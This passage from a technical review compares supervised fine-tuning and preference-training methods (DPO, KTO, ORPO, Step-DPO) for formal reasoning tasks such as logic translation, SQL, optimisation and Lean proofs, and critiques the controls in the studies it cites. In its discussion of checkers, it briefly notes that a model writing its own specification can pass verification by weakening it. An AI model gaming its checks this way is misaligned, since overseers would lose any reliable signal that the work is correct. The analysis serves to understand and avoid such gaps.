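| GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5 | 29.7 | 37.6 |

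SFT produced most of the improvement in the first three models and made the fourth worse. The method also uses DPO, but no row isolates its effect, so these results can't show whether it helped.

Finding a plan is also weak evidence that the translation is correct. If the text asks for two deliveries but the formal goal contains only one, the planner will find a plan more easily than it would for the correct goal.

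### Optimisation models and verified programs

Optimisation solvers have the same limitation. Suppose a chair takes two hours to make and earns a profit of 20, and a workshop has 40 hours of labour and enough wood for 15 chairs. The correct model limits the number of chairs x by 2x ≤ 40 and x ≤ 15, so the best profit is 300. If the translation omits the wood limit, the solver returns 20 chairs and a profit of 400. It reports both solutions as optimal, and ranking the models by profit would favour the wrong one.

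Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMOPT*, therefore relied on human experts for the labels. GPT-4 wrote optimisation models and solver code for a large set of problems, and the experts marked each answer as right or wrong, as KTO requires. The researchers first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by SFT on answers that the experts had approved, then applied KTO to the marked ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved correctly:

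| Test set | SFT only | SFT + KTO |
|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Mamo Easy | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Mamo Complex | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| IndustryOR | 43.0 | 46.0 |
| NLP4LP | 64.9 | 83.8 |
| ComplexOR | 54.6 | 72.7 |

The two large gains come from the smallest sets. The first four sets have 100 problems each, while the percentages for NLP4LP and ComplexOR fit totals of only 37 and 11. If those totals are right, KTO added 18 correct answers across about 450 problems, including seven on NLP4LP and two on ComplexOR. It never lowered a score, which is encouraging, but the average gain is about four points.

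The results in both columns include a correction loop that lets the language model revise its work up to 12 times. The loop mattered far more than KTO. Without it, the KTO-trained model solved only 57% of NL4Opt and 18% of ComplexOR. *COOPA* (2026) points out that the loop responds to execution errors and solver logs, so an optimisation model that runs but is mathematically wrong can go uncorrected. The expert labels are the part of the method that could catch an error like the missing wood.

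Program verifiers give a much stronger guarantee. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, tries to prove that a program meets its written specification for every permitted input. But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that the specification may be too weak. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. A correct program can also fail if it lacks hints the verifier needs, such as a statement of what stays true on each pass through a loop. A rejected program is therefore not always wrong, which matters when making preference pairs from the results. There has been little training of any kind on such verifiers so far, and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes even the reinforcement learning work as new and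 thin.

### How much of correctness each checker covers

| Output | What the checker can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SQL query | It returns the same result as a reference query on one database | Differences that appear only with other data |
| Controller | It obeys a set of rules in every situation that the model allows | Missing rules, and events outside the model |
| Plan | Every action is possible and the goal is reached | A wrong description of the task, and wasted steps |
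| Planning problem | At least one plan exists | A wrong goal or wrong starting facts |
| Optimisation model | The solution is the best one for the model as written | Missing or wrong constraints |
| Program in Dafny | It meets its specification for every permitted input | A specification that is too weak |

NuSMV and Dafny cover every case within their models and specifications, but someone has to write those correctly first. If the language model writes both the program and the specification, it can pass verification by writing a weaker specification. The SQL checker uses a reference query to represent the intended meaning, so the model can't weaken the test this way, but the checker compares the two queries on only one set of data.

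That gap is the easiest to narrow. Running both queries on several databases would soon distinguish the query that counts customers from the one that counts orders. Spider has extra databases for this purpose, but Liu and colleagues note that they cover only its development questions, not the training questions, which supply the preference pairs.

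## How should supervised fine-tuning and preference data be combined?

Most studies of formal tasks train in two stages, first SFT on outputs that the checker accepts and then a preference loss on pairs. A model new to a formal language may rarely write a correct answer, which leaves few correct answers to use in preference pairs. SFT makes correct answers common enough to sample, and preference training then makes them more probable than the remaining near misses. The evidence for this order is fairly good, but the second stage's contribution is much less clear because few studies have tested whether more SFT would do as well.

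### Why SFT usually comes first

The formula behind DPO shows how much the starting model matters. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and β at 0.1, the odds of a correct answer are about 22,000 times higher in the ideal model than in the starting model. A model that answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts would rise to 96%, while one that does so once in a million attempts would reach only 2%.

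Sampling sets a tighter limit in practice. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 16 attempts will produce a correct answer for only about 15% of prompts, and the rest will yield no preference pairs. With a 30% chance, nearly every prompt will get a correct answer. SFT alone can raise the success rate this much, as it did for Phi-3.5, whose share of correct FOLIO verdicts rose from 6% to 58%.

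SFT has no direct way to make wrong answers less likely, and it often makes them more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on the chosen replies from a chat dataset and tracked the probability of both the chosen and rejected replies. Both became more probable, and a rejected reply sometimes became more probable than the chosen one. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, saw the same thing when they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on correct solutions to school mathematics problems.

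Preference training after SFT can make a model solve problems more consistently. Before training, Ganguly and colleagues' largest model solved 153 problems in some but not all of its four attempts. After SFT, it solved 54% of these every time, and after DPO, 72%. After SFT, the model already solved 99.9% of all test problems at least once, so DPO could only make it more reliable.

Whether SFT or DPO scores higher can also depend on what a test measures. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model with each method, on the same data and budget. The test supplied two answers and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. On one set of questions, the model scored 56.4% before training, 58.3% after SFT and 91.7% after DPO. DPO directly trains the quantity that this test measures, but the test never required the model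 to write an answer.

### What the preference stage adds

The table gives the gain of each preference stage over the model it started from. Scores are percentages and gains are percentage points. A range covers several models or datasets.

| Study | Preference stage | Test | Before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vishwanadha and colleagues | DPO | FOLIO | 49.7 to 58.4 | −14.8 to +11.0 |
| Vishwanadha and colleagues | KTO | FOLIO | 49.7 to 58.4 | +0.9 to +12.4 |
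| Vishwanadha and colleagues | DPO | ProofWriter | 46.1 to 88.9 | −6.8 to −0.1 |
| Vishwanadha and colleagues | KTO | ProofWriter | 46.1 to 88.9 | +2.1 to +4.2 |
| Lee and colleagues | Ranking and SFT losses, added | Proofs completed | 0.1 to 5.6 | +1.8 to +4.2 |
| Ganguly and colleagues | DPO | Correct in all four attempts | 89.2 to 97.1 | +1.1 to +2.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | DPO, query only | BIRD | 58.8 | −0.2 |
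| Liu and colleagues | DPO, with reasoning | BIRD | 59.0 | +2.5 |
| Xin and colleagues | DPO | MiniF2F, 2,048 passes | 70.4 | +0.5 |
| Li and colleagues | DPO | Optimisation, 32 attempts | 50.0 | +2.0 |
| Li and colleagues | DPO with both changes | Optimisation, 32 attempts | 50.0 | +5.3 |
| Shi and colleagues | DPO, four rounds | MiniF2F, one attempt | 32.3 to 34.4 | +3.7 to +4.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | DPO after GRPO | Lean statements | 45 and 69 | +5 and +10 |

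The tests differ too much to rank the methods by comparing rows, but most gains are between one and five points. All the losses come from DPO on translations into logic and on bare SQL queries, where right and wrong answers may differ by only a few symbols.

Some of the gains may restore performance lost during SFT, like Qwen's on FOLIO. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which an 8-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning in 64.5% of answers after SFT. The paper reports that DPO brought the reasoning back and recovered part of what the model had lost on benchmarks. A lower learning rate during SFT might avoid some of this damage. In tests on instruction following, *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) found that it led to better models after DPO.

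### Alternating SFT, DPO and GRPO

In expert iteration, Xin and colleagues choose how to train the prover after each round of search based on how many new proofs it finds. When a round finds many, they return to the base model and train it by SFT on everything collected so far. When a round finds few, they apply DPO to the current prover, using the tactics that caused errors as rejected examples.

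This makes sense, because a few new proofs barely change a large SFT dataset, while the same search may have produced many failed tactics. But each SFT round starts again from the base model, so it discards the weight changes from any earlier DPO round and keeps only the proofs that the DPO-trained prover found. Xin and colleagues don't say how much data counts as "substantial", and they don't compare the rule with using SFT in every round.

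Yu and colleagues trained a model to translate mathematics into Lean, first with GRPO and then with DPO. Only the DPO stage used a prover's results, so it added new information as well as changing the loss.

Adding a GRPO loss to a DPO loss seems to help little when both rely on the same signal, whether the answer is correct. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with known answers. They paired every correct solution to a problem with every incorrect one, averaged the DPO loss over these pairs, and added the GRPO loss for the same solutions. The results were about the same as with DPO alone. Using all the pairs was also no better than picking one at random.

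### Adding a likelihood term to DPO

SFT and DPO can also run at the same time. Pang and colleagues added an SFT term for the chosen answer to the DPO loss:

−log σ(β · h) − (α / n) · log π(y⁺ | x).

Here h is the gap that DPO widens, n is the number of tokens in the chosen answer, and α sets the weight of the new term. They tried values of α from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1. Each round of their method, iterative reasoning preference optimisation, has three steps:

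1. The current model writes 20 or 30 solutions to each training problem.
2. A program compares the final answers with the known ones and pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones.
3. The model trains on the pairs with the combined loss, then becomes the starting point and the reference model for the next round.

The earlier example of a falling chosen answer shows what the new term does. With β at 0.1, DPO lowered the loss from 0.693 to 0.220 while the chosen answer's log-probability fell from −20 to −24. If that answer has 40 tokens, the new term rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but the total loss still falls from 1.19 to 0.82, so the term does not prevent such a change. It does affect the next step. By then, the DPO part's upward push on the chosen answer has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.02 per unit of log-probability. The new term adds a constant 0.025, which more than doubles the push and keeps it above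 0.025 however large the gap grows.

Pang and colleagues tested the term with Llama-2-70B-chat on school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH). The table shows accuracy after one round:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
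| SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Adding the supervised term to the DPO loss raised scores by 11 points on GSM8K, five on MATH and two on ARC-Challenge. Running SFT before plain DPO did not give the same benefit. On GSM8K, plain DPO made the chosen answers less probable, especially when it started from the SFT model, whereas the combined loss made them more probable. More rounds of training raised the GSM8K score further, to 81.6% after four. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round reached only 74.8%, so new pairs from the improved model helped more than extra pairs from the old one.

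These results are now mainly of historical interest. Within a year or so, a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 47.4% on a sample of the MATH problems before any further training. Lanchantin and colleagues, including three of Pang's co-authors, later started from the same model, added the term to DPO and found no benefit.

The likely reason is that Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the pairs more often. In Pang's experiment, the model could train for up to 5,000 steps on solutions from the start of the round, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues sampled new solutions from the updated model every 100 steps or fewer. With such frequent sampling, the chosen answers lost little probability, so the term had little to correct. They also noticed that dividing by length can favour short answers. They did not test the term with fixed pairs, where it would be most likely to help.

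The best weight is also uncertain. On a chat benchmark, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) got its best result with a weight of 0.03 and treated 0.5 as the maximum.

There is little evidence from formal tasks. Liu and colleagues found that adding an SFT term, like other changes they tried, made little difference on bare SQL queries. Lee and colleagues added an SFT term to their ranking loss but reported no run without it. Pang and colleagues left open whether the term is necessary when the preference pairs come from other models. Vishwanadha and colleagues used such pairs for FOLIO, and DPO on them lowered Gemma's score by 15 points, so adding the term there would be a useful test.

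### ORPO, a single stage

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does away with the separate SFT stage and the reference model. Hong and colleagues define the odds of an answer as p / (1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The loss is

−log p⁺ + λ · (−log σ(log(odds⁺ / odds⁻))),

where + marks the chosen answer and − the rejected one. The first part is ordinary SFT, averaged over the tokens. The second part falls as the odds of the chosen answer rise relative to those of the rejected one.

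Suppose p is 0.8 for the chosen answer and 0.7 for the rejected one. The odds are then 4 and 2.33, so ORPO's odds-ratio term is 0.46 before weighting. With λ at 0.1, a value Hong and colleagues used, this term adds 0.046 to an SFT loss of 0.223. ORPO is therefore mostly SFT, with a mild penalty for wrong answers.

On a chat benchmark, a 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 model scored 71.8% with ORPO, 50.6% with SFT followed by DPO, and 48.4% with SFT alone. ORPO's lead is suspiciously large. The two-stage training may have gone badly, since in the same set of experiments SFT with or without DPO left Llama-2 producing text that the benchmark could not score.

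ORPO saves memory and a training stage, but skipping that stage is a drawback for formal tasks. The most useful rejected answers are the mistakes a model still makes after SFT, and ORPO provides no SFT model to sample them from. The pairs have to come from other models or from the model before fine-tuning, whose mistakes may be mostly syntax errors. Hong and colleagues tested ORPO on chat and instruction data, where the pairs are made without a checker.

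### Can pairs teach a strict requirement?

Some researchers doubt that preference pairs suit tasks with definite right answers, and Mahesh (2025) makes the strongest claim in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*. The task, meant to counter gender stereotypes, was to complete a sentence such as "The doctor was …" in 8 to 15 words. Each sentence had to include at least one word from an "agentic" list, such as "ambitious" or "bold", and one from a "communal" list, such as "caring" or "loyal". A program can check this by searching for the words.

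Mahesh trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT and with DPO, using three random seeds for each. SFT used 750 sentences that had both traits. DPO used 750 pairs, in which the chosen sentence had both traits and the rejected one was unbalanced. The share of the model's sentences that met the requirement was 99.87% after SFT and 4.51% after DPO.

Mahesh concludes that a preference pair can rank one answer above another but cannot specify that an answer must have two properties at once. Mahesh extends this conclusion to reinforcement learning from human feedback, IPO and KTO.

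The argument does not hold in general. A preference label can depend on any property of an answer, including whether it has both traits. If every sentence with both traits beats every sentence without them, the ranking captures the whole requirement, and the ideal model from the DPO formula would nearly always meet it unless the starting model very rarely did. The argument is even weaker for KTO, which needs no pairs and can use a "good" label that simply means the sentence has both traits.

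The choice of rejected sentences offers a better explanation. Mahesh's example of a rejected sentence, "ambitious and driven to create bold structures", has only agentic words. If every rejected sentence had just one of the two traits, the pairs contained nothing to discourage sentences with neither, which made up 66% of the DPO model's output. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.2, the rejected answer 0, and a third answer 0.8. The DPO loss is zero, although the model usually gives an answer that never appeared in the pairs. The SFT loss would be zero only if the chosen answer had a probability of 1.

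The set-up also favoured SFT. DPO started from the chat model with no SFT stage, used a quarter of SFT's learning rate, and made only about 140 updates. The SFT sentences came from 18 templates filled with words that the test searched for. Mahesh gives no score for the 8-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning, so DPO may have raised or lowered it. Three other models that had not been fine-tuned for the task, including GPT-4o, never combined the two traits, which suggests that the 8-billion-parameter model rarely did so before DPO.

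DPO has helped models meet strict requirements when they already produced valid answers often. A translation of a FOLIO story runs only if every formula in it is well formed, and DPO after SFT cut Qwen's syntax errors from 13.2% to 4.6%. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the 8-billion-parameter model still wrote out its reasoning in about a third of its answers before DPO, and DPO restored the reasoning in the rest.

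A weaker version of the criticism is sound. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that DPO is insufficient for reasoning because it doesn't necessarily make correct answers more likely. In its experiments, the reward for chosen answers stopped growing late in training while the reward for rejected ones fell sharply. This is a good reason to add some form of SFT, but it doesn't show that preference pairs are useless for right-or-wrong tasks. A fair test of Mahesh's claim would start with SFT on some of the balanced sentences and include neutral sentences among the rejected ones.

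### The control that most studies lack

A gain after preference training has at least two possible causes. The model may have learned from the rejected answers, or it may have benefited from more training on correct ones. Further SFT on the chosen answers alone, from the same starting model and with the same amount of compute, would separate the two.

A few studies have run this control or a similar one, with mixed results. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the chosen answers beat plain DPO on both mathematics tests but lost to DPO with the likelihood term on all three tests. Doubling the SFT data raised the GSM8K score only from 65.2% to 66.9%, so a shortage of correct examples doesn't explain why SFT lost to DPO with the likelihood term on that test.

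Three studies described earlier also compare DPO with SFT. In the logic experiments of Jiao and colleagues, DPO clearly beat SFT on correct solutions, but it did slightly worse than SFT on the puzzle clues of Schrader and colleagues. Ganguly and colleagues matched the compute exactly and found that DPO had only slightly higher average accuracy than further SFT.

SFT and DPO may also change the model in different ways. In the experiment with matched compute, further SFT reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once from 71.5% to 70.0%, while DPO left it almost unchanged at 71.8%. The extra SFT may have made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve but less able to solve some others. The gap between the two methods is only 18 problems out of 1,000, so the experiment needs repeating.

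Rejected answers can therefore help, but the benefit varies widely and is sometimes absent. The main studies of translation into logic and of proof search don't show how much rejected answers contribute, because Vishwanadha and colleagues, Xin and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all compare the preference stage with the model it started from. The closest thing to a control in Lean is Bourigault's comparison, in which DPO did slightly worse than SFT, but the preference pairs contained a known shortcut.

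BFS-Prover partly isolates the effect of the rejected tactics, because they were the only new data in its DPO stage. The chosen tactics came from finished proofs, and the SFT stage had already trained on all of those for three epochs, so more SFT would probably have added little. But the DPO stage added only about one solved problem.

The control matters more for the FOLIO translations, where Qwen's gain was much larger. It would mean training the SFT model again on the 10,000 chosen translations, without the rejected ones. This would need no new data, because the chosen translations came from the same pool as the SFT examples.

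## How does this differ from preference training for general reasoning?

Preference training for general reasoning uses the same losses as preference training for formal reasoning, but it usually checks less of each answer. When a model solves a school mathematics problem in plain English, an answer key checks only the final number, whereas Lean checks every line of a proof. Some formal tasks, including translation into logic, fall between the two.

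### A large model teaches a small one

In *Self-Refine Instruction-Tuning for Aligning Reasoning in Language Models*, Ranaldi and Freitas (2024) wanted small models to reason step by step as well as large ones do. The students were Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, and the teachers were Llama-2-70B, Mixtral and GPT-3.5. Four of the six main tasks were multiple-choice questions about science, common sense, physical objects and social situations. The other two, GSM8K and MultiArith, were arithmetic word problems.

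The student first went through SFT on the teacher's step-by-step answers. It then answered each training question twice, once with "Let's think step by step" in the prompt and once without. The chosen answer was the student's step-by-step answer if it contained the correct result, and otherwise the teacher's answer. The rejected answer was the student's reply to the plain prompt, even if it was correct.

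The loss was standard DPO with β = 0.1 and the student after SFT as the reference model. It treated both answers as replies to the step-by-step prompt, so it trained the student to write out its reasoning when asked, without any check on whether that reasoning was sound.

The table shows the accuracy of the smaller Llama student when trained and tested on the same task, with Llama-2-70B as its teacher. The untrained student and the teacher also received the step-by-step prompt.

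| Task | Untrained | SFT | SFT + DPO | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 49.5 | 65.3 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.8 | 71.4 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Physical situations (PIQA) | 63.8 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 85.6 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 51.3 | 62.8 | 66.2 | 66.9 |
| GSM8K | 71.3 | 71.2 | 76.9 | 77.8 |
| MultiArith | 72.6 | 75.6 | 85.8 | 92.3 |

DPO added between 3 and 10 points, and the student nearly matched its teacher on every task except MultiArith. In a separate test with fewer demonstrations, DPO alone did better than SFT alone, and the two together did best.

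Ranaldi and Freitas conclude that the second stage, DPO, also helps on unfamiliar kinds of task, but their results only partly support this. After training on any one of the four quizzes, the student scored between 61.2% and 68.7% on GSM8K, below its 71.3% before training, so DPO recovered only some of the accuracy lost during SFT.

The scores also look high for such a small model. Pang and colleagues measured 55.6% on GSM8K for a Llama-2 chat model ten times the size, before they trained it further. Ranaldi and Freitas mark answers by string matching, and if the match can occur anywhere in the output, a long answer has more chances to pass. One of the teacher's demonstrations discusses all four options of a quiz question before picking one, so it would pass such a test whichever option it picked. Since DPO here trains the student to write longer answers, part of the improvement could come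 from the marking.

### Corrupted digits and single steps

In one GSM8K problem, Tina earns $18 an hour, and one and a half times as much after the eighth hour of a shift. She works ten hours a day for five days. Each day she earns 8 × 18 = 144 dollars at the normal rate and 2 × 27 = 54 dollars in overtime, so the answer is 5 × 198 = 990 dollars.

*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2025) makes preference pairs from the written solutions that come with such problems. Each step of a solution serves as a chosen answer, and the rejected answer is either the same step with every digit replaced at random or a step written by a weaker model. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) uses mistakes that a model made in its own solutions. GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step in each solution with a wrong final answer, and the model then continues several times from the steps before it. When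 a continuation reaches the right answer, its first step becomes the chosen one.

Tina's problem could give these pairs:

| Method | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranaldi and Freitas | The problem | A worked solution that contains 990 | "990", with no working |
| PORT, with random digits | The problem | 8 × 18 = 144 | 3 × 70 = 926 |
| Step-DPO | The problem and the step 8 × 18 = 144 | 2 × 27 = 54 | 2 × 18 = 36 |

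Corrupting steps with random digits produces mistakes that few models would make, but training on them still helped. Falcon2, an 11-billion-parameter model, scored 54.7% on GSM8K before training, 55.4% after SFT and 58.9% after DPO on the corrupted steps. It scored 56.1% when a 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the steps instead. Lahlou and colleagues corrupted the digits in those steps too, because some of the steps could have been valid.

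KTO scored only 54.6% on the same pairs with random digits, although it had been more reliable than DPO on FOLIO. This may be because the corrupted steps keep every word of the correct step, and KTO penalises those shared words too.

Step-DPO's pairs have the same form as those of a step-by-step theorem prover, with the earlier steps in place of the proof state and the next step in place of the tactic. Lai and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO suits long solutions badly because most wrong solutions begin correctly, so rejecting the whole solution also penalises its good steps. They compared the two methods on the MATH benchmark, with 5,000 training examples each:

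| Model | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

The comparison somewhat favours Step-DPO, because its data include GPT-4's or a person's judgement of where each solution failed. On-policy data also mattered. The smaller model reached only 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote the corrected steps instead of the model itself.

### Separate losses for the parts of an answer

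A more recent method divides each answer into a restatement of the question, the reasoning and the final answer. Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, took preference data from Math Stack Exchange, a website where people answer each other's mathematics questions, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in these three parts. The loss is

w₁ · L(restatement) + w₂ · L(reasoning) + w₃ · L(final answer) + w₄ · L(whole response),

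where each L is a DPO loss and the weights w set the emphasis.

With separate losses, a model can keep learning the hard part of a response after it has learned the easy part. Suppose β is 0.1, and the model has opened a gap of 30 between the two final answers but none between the two pieces of reasoning. Ordinary DPO adds the gaps, so its weight on the whole pair drops from 0.5 to 0.05. The separate loss for the reasoning still has a weight of 0.5, before multiplication by w₂.

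Kachroo and colleagues trained two models in three stages, emphasising first the restatement, then the reasoning, then both. The table shows accuracy before training, after ordinary DPO and after the third stage of HIPO:

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B: before | DPO | HIPO | Llama-3.1 8B: before | DPO | HIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 77.8 | 90.1 | 81.8 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| MATH500 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 66.5 | 47.1 | 48.3 | 47.3 |
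| Gaokao2023 | 58.6 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 46.4 |
| Minerva | 48.3 | 48.8 | 47.7 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 38.4 |
| AIME24 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 0.7 |

Qwen improved greatly on GSM8K and clearly on MATH500, but Llama gained little outside GSM8K and did worse on Minerva. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so Llama's drop there is about two problems. The ordinary DPO models trained on the original answers, without GPT-4.1's rewriting, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new loss from the effect of better-organised text. Running ordinary DPO on the rewritten answers would separate the two effects.

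The method also assumes that every part of the preferred answer is better than the corresponding part of the rejected one, but a wrong solution may still restate the question correctly.

### Who or what judges an answer?

Language models do much of the judging in general reasoning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes methods that get preferences between steps from stronger models, trained reward models or a model's evaluation of its own work. In the HIPO study, GPT-4.1 both rewrote the training answers and rated the coherence of the trained models' output, so its ratings may partly reflect a bias towards its own style. Ranaldi and Freitas had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 3. Correct answers without explanations averaged 1, the lowest mark, so the scale measured explanation more than correctness.

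A solver or proof assistant applies fixed rules, but so does the program that compares final answers in mathematics, as in the iterative reasoning preference optimisation of Pang and colleagues. An exact judge is therefore not unique to formal tasks, and it does not prevent the problems that DPO has with them. In *BPO*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each mathematics problem and paired right ones with wrong ones. Their Qwen model averaged 35.0% on five competition tests before training and 41.0% after DPO, while a version that another team had trained with SFT averaged 44.4%. Sun and colleagues attribute DPO's lower score to the fall in the probability of the chosen answers.

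Their remedy replaces β · h in the DPO loss with the smaller of two numbers, β · u(y⁺) and −α · β · u(y⁻), where α is a setting between 0 and 1. The loss can then fall only if the smaller number rises. In the earlier example of a chosen answer that lost probability, DPO's loss fell, but the new loss would rise from 0.693 to 0.913. With this change, the Qwen model averaged 46.7%.

Formal tasks still need a less exact judge for questions of meaning. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics in Lean, points out that a statement may compile even if it replaces the exercise with an easier theorem. Yu and colleagues therefore used a language model as a judge, and the LLMOPT team relied on human experts.

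### Can the judge check each step?

Ranaldi and Freitas used a quiz question about which form can be made into a triangle, with the options ice, steam, water and salt water. GPT-3.5's reasoning is that someone could carve a block of ice into a triangular shape. This is sensible, but no program can verify it from agreed rules. Lean, by contrast, checks every tactic against its rules and returns an error if the tactic breaks them.

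Arithmetic lies in between. A calculator can confirm that 2 × 27 = 54, but not that 27 dollars is the right overtime rate.

Many researchers therefore infer the quality of a step from what happens afterwards, as Jiao and colleagues did for LogiQA. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a version of Step-DPO that labels steps this way, using at least eight completions for each. This avoids the original method's reliance on GPT-4 or human labels, which Xu, Mao and colleagues criticise in *Full-Step-DPO*. But it can mislabel a good step if the model can't finish the problem, or a bad one if the model later corrects it. Shi and colleagues' scores for Lean tactics can also undervalue a good step, although Lean at least determines whether the step is valid.

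Some formal tasks don't show where an error occurred. When a model translates a FOLIO story into logic, Prover9 returns one verdict for the whole story, so a wrong verdict doesn't show which formula caused it. In that respect, the translation is more like a GSM8K solution than a Lean proof.

### Can a right answer hide wrong reasoning?

Suppose a model misreads Tina's contract and applies overtime after 40 hours a week instead of eight hours a shift. It still gets the correct total, 40 × 18 + 10 × 27 = 990 dollars. The mistake would change the total if Tina worked one 12-hour day and four seven-hour days, because she would earn 756 dollars but the weekly rule would give 720. Since the faulty solution matches the answer key for the original problem, preference training could use it as the chosen answer.

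Lai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that GPT-4 or a person check the chosen steps. Ranaldi and Freitas also warn that a correct prediction does not guarantee that the written steps produced it.

The verdict in the SAT story from FOLIO was also correct by luck. Using a formal language did not prevent this, because the label covered only the conclusion. Changing Tina's working hours would expose the mistake in her problem, and testing another conclusion from the same premises would expose the one in the SAT story.

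A Lean proof of a fixed, trusted statement does not have this weakness. It can contain pointless steps, but every step the proof depends on must be valid.

### How many outputs count as correct?

General and formal reasoning tasks both allow many correct outputs. Tina's pay can also be calculated as 50 × 18 + 10 × 9, counting all her hours at the normal rate and then adding the overtime bonus. A theorem has many proofs, and a sentence has many equivalent formulas, so SFT on a single reference has the same drawback for both kinds of task, which is that it trains the model on only one of the correct outputs.

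Small changes usually matter more in formal reasoning, where changing one symbol in a formula is more likely to introduce an error than rewording a plain-language explanation. The distinction is not strict, because changing one digit can also ruin a calculation, as PORT's corrupted digits show.

Multiple-choice quizzes have the opposite problem, because the answer key can reject defensible answers. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a dog needs besides water and nourishment. The key accepts "lots of attention" but not "petted" or "bone", though a dog owner could defend either. A solver can accept an equivalent formula that a human annotator would mark wrong, but this key rejects "petted" however good the argument for it is.

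Logically equivalent versions of a problem can differ in difficulty for a model. *MathAdv* (2026) found that theorem provers' success changed when researchers reworded problems without changing their meaning. Training pairs that use only one wording of each problem would not directly teach a model to handle other wordings.

### Does training on one kind of task help with the other?

None of the preference-pair experiments described so far measures this transfer directly. The studies of logic translation and Lean tested their models on formal tasks, while Ranaldi and Freitas, Lahlou and colleagues, Lai and colleagues, and Kachroo and colleagues tested theirs on general ones. Other kinds of training provide some evidence.

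Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Informal to Formal*, added about 14,000 examples in five formal languages, including Lean and Dafny, to two general SFT datasets. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset with and without the addition:

| Test | UltraChat | UltraChat + formal | Tulu 3 | Tulu 3 + formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 17.5 | 16.2 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | 61.3 | 62.3 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
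| General reasoning (BBH) | 62.6 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 63.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 19.5 | 31.7 | 64.0 | 64.6 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 36.4 | 35.2 | 48.8 | 49.4 |

Cao and colleagues suggest that formal data may improve mathematics, reasoning and coding, but nine of the ten changes are small, and four of those nine are losses. The exception is a 12-point rise on HumanEval after training on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations. That model did not improve on the other coding test, so it may have learned HumanEval's format rather than how to program better.

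The same study has weak evidence of transfer in the other direction, from general data to formal tasks. A Llama model with SFT on the formal examples alone averaged 16.3% on formal tasks, while one whose training also included Tulu 3 averaged 20.5%. But the first model started from Meta's chat-tuned version and the second from the base version, so the general data may not be the cause of the difference.

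Transfer works better when the training and test tasks both involve logic. *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (2025) reports that adding formal-language data to the training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its scores by 3 to 17 points. The largest gains came when the training and test data were of the same type. But transfer can fail even within Lean. In *Ineq-Comp* (2025), a prover fine-tuned on about 8,000 proofs of inequalities built from simpler inequalities improved on similar problems but not meaningfully on new kinds.

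Computer code is also a formal language, and it offers a larger test. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) concluded that training on code improves mathematical reasoning. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later used a corpus of 10 trillion tokens to separate executable programs from text that mixes code with explanation. Training on the programs alone improved coding but competed with complex mathematics. Mixtures of code or mathematics with explanatory text better explained the gains in reasoning. If the same holds for logic, formulas alone would transfer less well than formulas with written reasoning, but nobody has shown this for preference pairs.

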